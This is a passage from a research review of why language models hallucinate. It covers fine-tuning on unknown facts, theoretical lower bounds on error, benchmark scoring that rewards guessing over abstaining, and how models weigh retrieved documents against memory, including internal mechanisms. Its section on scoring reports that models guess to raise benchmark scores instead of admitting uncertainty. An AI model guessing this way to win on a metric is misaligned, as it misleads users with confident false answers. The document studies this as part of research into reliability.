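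To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. Partly realistic names caused intermediate drops. Since the model was taught just as many unknown facts with the codes, they argue that a learned habit of guessing can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't quite rule out that explanation, though, because a model might learn to guess only when a name looks like a code.

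Dang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a model trained on new facts pays less attention to the person's name when it produces an answer. But in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, freezing the attention layers did nothing to prevent the damage. This isn't conclusive, because attention patterns can still shift when the layers around them change. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to the original, accuracy on real-world questions improved considerably, even though attention to the names fell further. Weaker attention to names may therefore be more a symptom than a cause. The two groups agree that damage spreads through superficial similarity. Dang and colleagues found that it spread far more between questions with similar wording than between questions with similar meaning.

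### Training only on what the model already knows

The experiments so far used short questions with one answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, worked with longer answers and compared four ways to keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data:

- FLAME replaces the human-written answers with answers from the model itself, before fine-tuning.
- UNITcut removes claims to which the model gives a low probability.
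- Evidence Rewrite takes the model's own answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite asks the model five questions about each claim in the human-written answer, and removes claims that the model can't recall consistently.

They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 examples in each version, asked for biographies of 500 people, and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

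| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME didn't help, probably because the model's own answers contain false claims too. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused half the requests. Based on these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. UNITcut looks better for some uses, since it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost no supported ones. Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts each refusal as fully correct, on which Recall Rewrite rises from 34 to 76, and much of that gain comes from refusals. They found that almost all the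 people the model refused to describe were people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated.

In a further test, they varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Raising the share from none to half therefore made almost no difference, whereas in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment the damage grew steadily with the number of unknown facts. Refusals rose from 13 with the 50% version to 214 with the 100% version, although both contained the same 302 examples of refusals. The reason may be that a model learns to refuse when it lacks knowledge only if the other examples never require it to answer without knowledge.

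### Facts that the training data can't teach

Better training can help only with facts for which there is some evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model will make errors even if its training text contains none, because the text leaves out many facts that follow no pattern.

Their argument starts with a simpler task than writing. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with random false ones in equal parts, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. For the birthday of someone absent from the training data, the model can't do better than chance, because one date is right, 364 are wrong and nothing distinguishes them. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors in this test imply errors in writing:

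error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones, so V/E is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability are true. The proof requires only a weak version of calibration.

The next step is to estimate how many facts are missing. Here they use an old statistical result from Alan Turing and I. J. Good: the share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, then roughly 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the data never gave. With high probability,

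error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The usual summary is that if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model gets at least 20% wrong. The other terms matter, however. For a perfectly calibrated model and a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is about 18%.

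The theorem uses facts mentioned once in the training data only to estimate how many facts are missing from it altogether. It doesn't imply that the model forgets facts it has seen once, so if Lind's employer appears in one training text, the theorem doesn't predict that the model will get it wrong. Slow learning and interference are also better explanations than the theorem for why KILM failed to reproduce most of the descriptions it had trained on.

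The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates this as a difference between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Many real facts fall between the two. For example, a scientist with a Swedish name is more likely to have a Swedish employer, so a model can do better than chance when guessing the employers of scientists it has never read about, and its wrong guesses will also be more convincing. The theorem also assumes that the training data has no errors and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these two assumptions fail.

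The assumption of calibration limits the result most. Ordinary training on text encourages calibration, because a badly calibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. But the further training that turns such a model into an assistant can make it less calibrated. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates but is very badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no such further training. Kalai and Vempala made the same point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier proof that left out prompts and abstention.

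*Innovation* (2026) objects that the bound in the earlier proof guarantees nothing once the training corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible statements missing from it. The 2025 formula has no term comparing the two, but facts that appear only once may also become rarer as a corpus grows. In a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical".

### Scoring that rewards guessing

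Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still guess, even if they could learn to abstain, because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most of these tests, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the answer "Uppsala" has a 20% chance of being right, guessing it earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. Any guess that might be right therefore has a better average score than abstaining.

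They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above t. At t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so the Uppsala guess would have an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions, either normally or with a safeguard that had them answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. Without the safeguard, all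 four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

This is good evidence that ordinary scores discourage abstention, but weaker evidence that they cause hallucination in released models, because nobody trained a model under each scoring system and compared the results. Developers also have reasons besides leaderboard scores to reduce false answers. When the 2025 paper appeared, OpenAI, which employed three of its four authors, said that GPT-5 still hallucinated, but significantly less.

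### When the fact is in the prompt

The argument about rare facts doesn't apply when the prompt contains the fact. A model can learn the rule "give the employer listed in the record" from millions of examples about other people, even though Lind's employer may be arbitrary. This fits Kochelka and colleagues' finding that large models state facts about invented names almost perfectly.

Models can still fail to follow such a rule, and Kalai and colleagues' more general theorem covers this. Their example is an old type of language model that sees only the last two words. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, so on average it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. The prompt contains the necessary information, but the model can't use it. Current models can look back much further, and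 the theorem gives no estimate of how often they would pick the wrong number from a long table.

The argument about scoring does apply to grounded generation, particularly when the source lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with search still scores better by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. If asked where Lind took her doctorate, a model might earn a point on an ordinary benchmark by answering "Oslo", but would earn nothing by answering that the record doesn't mention it.

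## When does a model override or over-trust the facts it is given?

Kochelka and colleagues told models to state every supplied fact, and large models nearly always did so, even when the facts were invented. Most real requests are less explicit. A user asks a question and software adds a document, but nobody tells the model what to do if the document contradicts what it learned in training, lacks the answer or is wrong. The model makes a mistake if it ignores a document that corrects an outdated memory, or if it follows one that is false or about another person.

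### When the source contradicts the model's memory

Researchers usually study contradictions with a substitution test. They take a question and a document that answers it, replace the answer with another of the same kind, and see which version the model gives. The test goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In their example, a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

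M = o / (o + s)

Here o is how often the model gives the original answer, and s is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, although they were common.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on questions with one retrieved passage each. When they replaced the answer in the passage with a substitute, the model rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. On questions from its training set, the original answer's share of the responses that gave either answer rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest. This share was also higher when the training passages often lacked the answer, because the model then had to learn to answer without them. Dziri and colleagues' conversation models learned to go beyond their source in much the same way. Part of the effect may come from the test itself, since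 people who read the altered passages picked out the substitute only 82% of the time.

Those models had memorized many of the answers during fine-tuning. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested general assistants on 1,294 questions and varied how wrong the document was. They multiplied drug doses by anything from 0.1 to 10, and changed names slightly or absurdly, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface. On questions the model could answer correctly without the document, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Opus was no more likely than GPT-4o to reject correct documents, since both models used the document 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong.

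Whether the model followed the document depended partly on its confidence, which Wu and colleagues measured as the probability it gave its own answer before seeing the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Models were also less likely to accept implausible values. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, but the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg or 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, it reasonably rejected that value but returned to its original wrong answer of 20 mg.

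Newer models can be even more compliant. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the questions were obscure, so the models may not have learned the answers. But even on the most popular third of the questions, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

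The rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In that condition, popular facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 85% of the least popular facts and 54% of the most popular.

Jeripity Venkata also tries to explain why the models tested by Longpre and colleagues tended to ignore contradicting passages, while those in a later study by Xie and colleagues followed them about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in existing passages, but the rest of the text still described the original person or country, so a model could detect the mismatch. Xie and colleagues used newly written passages without such traces. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on some of the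 test questions.

Some recent models are less easily misled. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), a false passage with no special instruction changed the answers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on only 42% to 54% of questions. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models again relied more on memory, but some of the smaller ones lacked the relevant knowledge. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so when they followed the prompt, they weren't overriding a remembered answer. Training the models to be assistants had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in Ministral's Instruct models, and rewording the question could have a larger effect than either.

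It is also unclear which facts are hardest to correct. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), they are facts that change over time or are in dispute, and changeability predicts the difficulty better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry didn't, but the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, such as authors and directors. If changeable facts are the hardest to correct, that is a problem for RAG, because they are a main reason for supplying a document. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final has learned that Argentina are the champions, and needs a document saying that Spain beat them.

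Whether a model follows the facts it is given also depends on the task. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini read a single altered table cell as accurately as an original one. On harder questions that required longer reasoning across the tables, its accuracy fell from 77% to 58% when the tables contradicted real-world facts.

Models can also misreport a source when asked only to say what it claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet official-sounding documents that made a conflicting claim. The model reported 66.7% of them faithfully when asked directly, but only 10.3% when it reasoned step by step first, because it often treated the document as a parody or thought experiment. In its written reasoning, the model assessed whether the source was credible, which the task didn't call for.

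### When the source lacks the answer

A document can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if the information in it makes some answer plausible. That answer may be false, and it doesn't have to be specified in advance, as it does when testing for entailment. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 human-labelled cases, so Joren and colleagues used it to sort larger sets of questions.

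Models abstained less when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, which is better evidence of a problem.

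But the models were also right 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the context supplied part of the answer, such as a film's cast, and the rest came from the model's memory, such as which actress had also played a role in *Married... with Children*. A system that blocked every answer with insufficient context would block these correct answers too.

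Somewhat newer models still guess when a passage lacks the answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one with the correct answer, one with a false answer and one with neither. For events after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 could answer fewer than 5% of the questions without a passage. When the passage contained no answer, it abstained only 60% of the time, although the prompt told it to abstain if neither the passage nor its own knowledge was enough. Most of the other 40% were probably guesses.

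Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this behaviour, as Do Rosario and colleagues' August 2026 test of commercial products shows. On the 18 questions that the document collection couldn't answer, the Gemini product nearly always gave an answer. OpenAI's product did so in 22.2% of trials, and the product from the researchers' own company, CustomGPT.ai, in 16.7%. Yet across all 1,000 questions, all three were right 97% to 98% of the time when they gave an answer.

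The Gemini product had the highest accuracy over all questions, 96.8%, because it almost never declined to answer, and CustomGPT.ai's product had the lowest, 86.6%. Correct answers from memory raised the Gemini product's score, and wrong ones were not penalized. The 18 missing-answer questions also made up less than 2% of the test, too few to change the average much.

Do Rosario and colleagues therefore also scored the products with a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, and counted any answer to a missing-answer question as wrong. On this scoring, OpenAI's product averaged 0.862, Gemini's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767. There were so few missing-answer questions that only the gap between Gemini and the other two is clear. The prompts also differed, because CustomGPT.ai's product never received the instruction to decline, though it still declined most often.

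The difference may be partly due to what each product's search returned. In the logs, when the CustomGPT.ai product declined a question that the documents could answer, its search had returned nothing to cite in 89% of cases. The Gemini product had retrieved text attached to nearly every request, and it nearly always answered. Almost all the wrong answers from both products also came with retrieved text. A passage that looks relevant but doesn't answer the question may therefore be riskier than an empty search result.

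### When the source is wrong or about something else

Work on conversation systems had already identified irrelevant material as a problem. In *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe false replies that can result when a model is given a mismatched passage, or a correct one containing details the conversation doesn't need.

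A medical experiment from September 2026 measured how much a model copies from such material. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, had LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text, write reports on 100 chest X-rays. Software found the three most similar X-rays from other patients and added their reports to the prompt. In a third condition, the added reports were deliberately mismatched. The findings in each generated report were then compared with the radiologist's, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

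| Other patients' reports in the prompt | Clinical F1 | Outputs repeating a finding from them | Outputs with an unsupported finding from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | – | – |
| From similar X-rays | 0.402 | 91% | 76% |
| Mismatched | 0.043 | 100% | 98% |

The model copied findings from other patients' reports almost every time, whether or not they applied to the patient. So F1 doubled with similar X-rays because their reports gave the model better material to copy, and even then three-quarters of the outputs contained an unsupported finding from someone else's report. Coincidence explains little of this, because when the model wrote without seeing the other reports, its unsupported findings matched them in only 18% of cases.

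It also copied whole phrases from the supplied reports, which may have been accurate but described other patients. With reports from similar X-rays, 95% of the outputs contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in another patient's report but not in the correct one. One such passage said that the patient's right breast was absent.

The search caused many of the mismatches because it mostly matched anatomy and the way the image was taken. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no recorded disease, it retrieved at least one report that described disease. LLaVA-1.5 is a small general-purpose model from 2023 that missed most findings in every condition, so these rates are weak evidence about specialised medical systems.

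Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found almost the opposite behaviour in a small Llama model. The test used 37 different questions about well-known facts, and the prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" or else reply "Not enough information". When the passages were true but off-topic, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages, it answered 83.7% correctly, so it had learned most of the answers. But the prompt in those runs told it to use its own knowledge, so the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their passages. Fasolino concludes that context replaces what the model knows, but the instruction to abstain could explain the abstentions on its own.

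The model did worse with passages that were on topic but altered. Of the questions it had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed on 35.7% when one passage was altered and 72.0% when all three were. Fasolino calls this the fooled rate, but it includes abstentions. With three altered passages, the model abstained in 63% of runs and repeated an altered detail in only 15%.

The Gemini product had a similar instruction to decline and almost never did. Both the models and the passages differ. Do Rosario and colleagues' collection included a document found specifically for each question, though in 18 cases it omitted the answer, while Fasolino's off-topic passages had nothing to do with the question. Telling which difference matters would require testing both kinds of passage on one model.

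### Does one tendency explain both failures?

The simplest explanation would be that a model overrides correct documents when it relies too little on its prompt, and repeats false ones when it relies too much. Instructions seem to change how much a model relies on its prompt. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from the document, they followed false sentences almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentences between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

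Lai and Huang compared instructions in more detail by using the same passages each time. Their ordinary prompt allowed both sources and told the model to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted. Another prompt, called Verify, told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then either use it as the main basis for the answer or abstain. These are the results for events from before the models' training data ended:

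| Model | False answer adopted: ordinary prompt | False answer adopted: Verify | Correct with true passage: ordinary prompt | Correct with true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

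The Verify prompt, which had models check the passage for relevance, sufficiency and consistency, made every model worse on both measures. A fluent false passage can pass all three checks. For example, one passage named Julian Castro as Joe Biden's nominee to run the US health department. Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini still correctly answered Xavier Becerra, but under Verify it answered "Castro". When asked to explain 31 similar answers about later events, o4-mini gave the false answer again in 27 and never mentioned a conflict with its prior knowledge.

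Telling a model to give the passage priority seems to cause most of the harm. On 902 questions about recent events, a prompt that did only this made all five models adopt false answers more often. Rates were lower with the Verify prompt, which adds a check, but the two prompts also differ in other wording. The models are all more than a year old, and Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check.

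With true passages, Verify lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 points, mostly because models abstained. These results don't fit a single level of trust, since models that simply trusted passages more should have used the true ones at least as often. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly with both the true and the false passage. For 186 of those questions, under Verify, it adopted the false answer when given the false passage and abstained when given the true one.

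At least two tendencies are probably involved. The first is how the model weighs its memory against the prompt, which depends on its confidence, the plausibility of the document and the instruction. This can explain both why models override supplied facts and why they over-trust them. The second is how readily the model answers at all, which matters most when the document lacks the answer. The Gemini product answered from memory in that situation, while Fasolino's Llama model failed to give facts it had in memory.

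Instructions can change both, but a model can't learn from them which documents are true. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave the model's own knowledge priority. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had abandoned under Verify, and accuracy with true passages was within a point of the ordinary prompt's. The prompt helped much less with events a model had never learned about. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini adopted 75% of the false answers, compared with 82% under the ordinary prompt.

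The same instruction could also do harm when a fact has changed since training. A model that relies on its memory over a correct document would still name Argentina as world champions. *FutureBench* largely avoids this problem because most of its questions are about dated events, and their answers stay the same. For a company's own records, the model usually has no useful memory, so it makes sense to give the record priority. The model will then copy an error such as Lind's mistyped birth year into the text.

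## What happens inside the network when a supplied fact is lost?

Tests of a model's answers can show that it ignored a document, but not where in the network the supplied fact was lost. To find out, researchers measure or alter the network's internal numbers while the model writes. Lind's employer is an example of the kind of fact they try to trace.

When the model reaches the end of "Marta Lind, a hydrologist at", attention heads called copying heads can raise the score of "Tartu" as the next word by copying it from her record. Later feed-forward layers may raise the score of "Uppsala" from memory.

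The words' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their final scores. If one word leads another by d points, it is e^d times as likely. Suppose "Tartu" leads "Uppsala" by 1.3 points after the copying heads have acted, which would make it almost four times as likely. If a later feed-forward layer adds 2 points to "Uppsala", then "Uppsala" leads by 0.7 points and is about twice as likely as "Tartu".

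If the heads copy "Tartu" only weakly, a much smaller contribution from memory produces the same wrong answer. A head could also copy the wrong part of the record, such as "Lund", or a later layer could cancel what a head has copied.

### Measuring the influence of source and memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the two influences separately in *ReDeEP*. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, using RAGTruth, a dataset of generated answers in which people have marked the hallucinations.

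Their External Context Score covers what attention brings in from the source. For each word the model writes and each attention head, they take the 10% of source tokens with the highest attention weights. They average the final-layer streams of those tokens into one list of numbers, e, and compare it with the final-layer stream x of the written word:

External Context Score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

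This score is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a head attends mainly to "Tartu" in the record, the score should be high when the model writes "Tartu" and lower when it writes "Uppsala".

The Parametric Knowledge Score covers what a feed-forward layer adds. Sun and colleagues convert the stream into word probabilities just before the layer (P) and just after it (Q), as if the network ended there. They then calculate how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

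JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × ln(P/M) over all words. If a layer changes nothing, the score is 0. If it lowers the probability of "Tartu" from 80% to 30% and raises that of "Uppsala" from 20% to 70%, the score is 0.13.

Sun and colleagues averaged the External Context Score and the Parametric Knowledge Score over each answer. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the External Context Score was higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger in copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). In the later feed-forward layers, the Parametric Knowledge Score was higher for hallucinated answers. They conclude that the model hallucinates when these layers add too much from memory and the network fails to use what the copying heads attend to.

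They call the scores proxies, and both have serious limitations. If the model writes "a hydrologist at Lund University" after attending to Lind's birthplace, the External Context Score may be high even though the claim is false. The Parametric Knowledge Score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a layer that corrected "Uppsala" to "Tartu" by the same amount would also score 0.13. A high score also doesn't mean that the model has a strong memory of the answer. The score was lower for questions that Llama could answer correctly without documents than for hallucinated answers.

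Only some heads copy text from the source, so a difference in 98% of all heads is also surprisingly broad if the problem lies in copying. The two groups of answers may differ in some more general way. RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summaries and descriptions written from data. If hallucinations are more common in one of these tasks, and its answers follow their sources more or less closely than the others do, that could produce the same correlation. Averaging over the whole answer makes this harder to rule out, because one wrong name in a long text barely changes the average.

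### Does the model attend to the fact and then lose it?

Sun and colleagues also altered the network to test for causes. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the output of the five feed-forward layers they most suspected by ten. Both changes affected the loss on truthful answers significantly more than the same changes to nearby heads or layers did.

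So these parts of the network matter for writing a supported answer. But the test used only truthful answers, and it doesn't show that the same parts cause hallucinations in a model that hasn't been tampered with. Damaging almost any part that helps a model read its prompt should make its answers worse. Multiplying a layer's output by ten is also far outside normal operation.

In another test, Sun and colleagues examined hallucinated answers directly. They split each source into passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model wrote the false or unsupported words. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage contained the information needed to expose the error, so the researchers conclude that the model more often loses information it has attended to than fails to attend to it.

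That conclusion is plausible, but the test is coarse. Lind's whole record would fit in one passage, so a head that attended to Lund would count as having found the right information about her employer. GPT-4o was also given a description of the error before it judged the passage. Sun and colleagues suggest that attention heads that suppress copied words may cause the loss. Other researchers have found such heads in language models, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

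They used their findings to build a correction method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN, where FFN means feed-forward network). It calculates a hallucination score for each token as the model writes:

hallucination score = α × (Parametric Knowledge Scores) − β × (External Context Scores)

The scores come from selected feed-forward layers and copying heads, and α and β are positive coefficients. When the result exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers for that token, without changing the model's weights. On RAGTruth, it multiplied the copying heads' outputs by 5 and the feed-forward layers' outputs by 0.2. On another dataset, it used 2 and 0.5.

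GPT-4o judged pairs of answers and found those written with AARF somewhat more truthful overall, but the prompt labeled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", which may have influenced its choice. AARF's success would support the idea that the balance between attention and memory matters, but it wouldn't show which of the two caused the original errors, because the method changes both at once.

### Which words depend on the source?

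A more direct test isolates the information that attention carries from one part of the prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. They separated rules, which are instructions on how to respond, from evidence, which contains the facts to use. An instruction to write Lind's details as a list would be a rule, and her record would be evidence.

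Researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the rule or the evidence. For example, a document gave the year as 2024 in one prompt and 2029 in the other. A simple classifier could identify from the models' internal states whether the same sentence was serving as an instruction, as evidence or as a distraction. But a model can represent a record as evidence and still get a fact from it wrong, such as a person's employer.

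Chen and colleagues call the information that attention brings in from the rule or the evidence its contribution. To estimate how a change in that contribution affects a word's score, they use

effect on score ≈ size of the change × sensitivity of the score × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction that raises the score most. The sign of cos θ shows whether a layer pushes towards the word or away from it, and pushes from different layers can cancel. The contribution itself grows in later layers, but the score becomes less sensitive to it, so the effect is largest in the middle-to-late layers.

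They then removed the contribution while the models wrote, and checked whether the required format or fact survived:

| What the text should contain | Normal generation | Contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Format required by the rule | 100% | 2.4–4.8% |
| Facts in answers that followed the evidence | 100% | 10.0–16.7% |
| Supported fact where an earlier answer had hallucinated | 61.5–62.3% | 7.7–13.5% |

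For the last row, the three models continued hallucinated answers from RAGTruth that had been cut off before the wrong fact. The paper doesn't name the models that wrote those answers, but they can't include Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, which were released after RAGTruth. With the evidence contribution intact, the tested models gave the supported fact about 62% of the time and so avoided most of the original errors. The drop after removal shows that they depended on the evidence to do so, but it can't show why other models had made those errors.

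For cases in which the tested models themselves chose the wrong word, Chen and colleagues tried strengthening the evidence. They measured how close a model was to the right choice with a decision margin:

margin = ln p(supported word) − ln p(strongest competitor)

If "Tartu" has a probability of 75% and "Uppsala" 20%, the margin is 1.3. If the probabilities are 30% and 60%, the margin is −0.7 and the model writes "Uppsala", because the model always chose the most likely word in these experiments.

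At the failed choices from RAGTruth, the margin was typically −5.4, which makes the competitor about 220 times as likely as the supported word. Even so, 28.8% of the continuations stated the supported fact, presumably because there was more than one way to word it. Adding the evidence contribution again at four times its normal strength raised this to 57.5%. Adding a random change of the same size gave 25.0%, so the improvement didn't come just from disturbing the network.

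This supports the idea that the right information often reaches the point of decision but is too weak to win. The strength needed depends on how far behind the supported word is:

strength needed ≈ −margin / gain in margin per unit of strength

With a margin of −2 and a gain of 0.5 per unit, the evidence would need a strength of 4. Such predictions matched the outcome in 79% of cases across rules and evidence. But even at a strength of 16, only 61.2% of the continuations stated the supported fact. The experiment also doesn't identify what put the competitor ahead, which could be a false memory or an earlier word in the answer that made another value more natural.

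The feed-forward layers are a source of false memories, but they also help the model use supplied facts. When Chen and colleagues weakened the updates from either type of layer at choices that depended on the evidence, the margin fell by 7.9 to 8.8 points for attention and 4.0 to 7.8 points for the feed-forward layers, depending on the model. AARF may therefore remove some of that help when it weakens the feed-forward layers.

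### Why the form can survive when the value is lost

A rule about format has to influence many choices throughout a text, such as brackets, headings and which items to include, while evidence matters most at the few points where the text states a fact. In "Marta Lind, a hydrologist at the University of Tartu", the model can produce most of the wording from its general knowledge of how newspapers introduce people, but it needs the record to choose "Tartu". If the evidence is too weak at that point, the model can name the wrong university even though the rest of the phrase is good.

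This fits the gap between form and value in the earlier experiments on appositives but doesn't fully test it. Chen and colleagues studied rules and evidence in separate tasks, so they didn't check whether removing the evidence from a text leaves its format intact. Their rules also came from the prompt, as instructions or labelled examples, whereas a model learns the form of an appositive in training.

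The separation is less clear than the examples suggest. When Chen and colleagues removed the evidence contribution, the first word to change came before the fact itself in 84% to 87% of cases, typically by six to eight tokens. For instance, a model might write "a hydrologist from" instead of "a hydrologist at", which then has to be followed by a country rather than an employer. These early changes typically occurred where the most likely word was only about 1.8 times as likely as the next, and the evidence influenced them mainly indirectly, through other tokens.

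A further test separated the evidence's direct effect on the fact from its effect through the preceding words. It kept those words fixed and removed only the evidence's direct contribution at the point where the model states the fact. The model then chose a different fact in 31.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% when the removed contribution came from an unrelated part of the prompt. The choice of fact therefore depends directly on the evidence, but part of the large drop in the earlier removal test probably came from changes to the preceding words.

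Chen and colleagues also used questions that required two passages, one to identify an intermediate person or thing and another to give the final fact. Removing either passage weakened the right answer, but when the model made its final choice, it drew mainly on the passage with the final fact. If an article had to establish that Lind won a prize and then name the city where the ceremony took place, an error about the prize could lead to the wrong city even if the model copied the city correctly.

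When two sources disagreed and the prompt named one as primary, weakening the primary source made its answer less likely, and weakening the other source made that answer more likely. Yet the models preferred the primary source's answer in only 28% to 35% of cases.

### Detecting errors from the internal state

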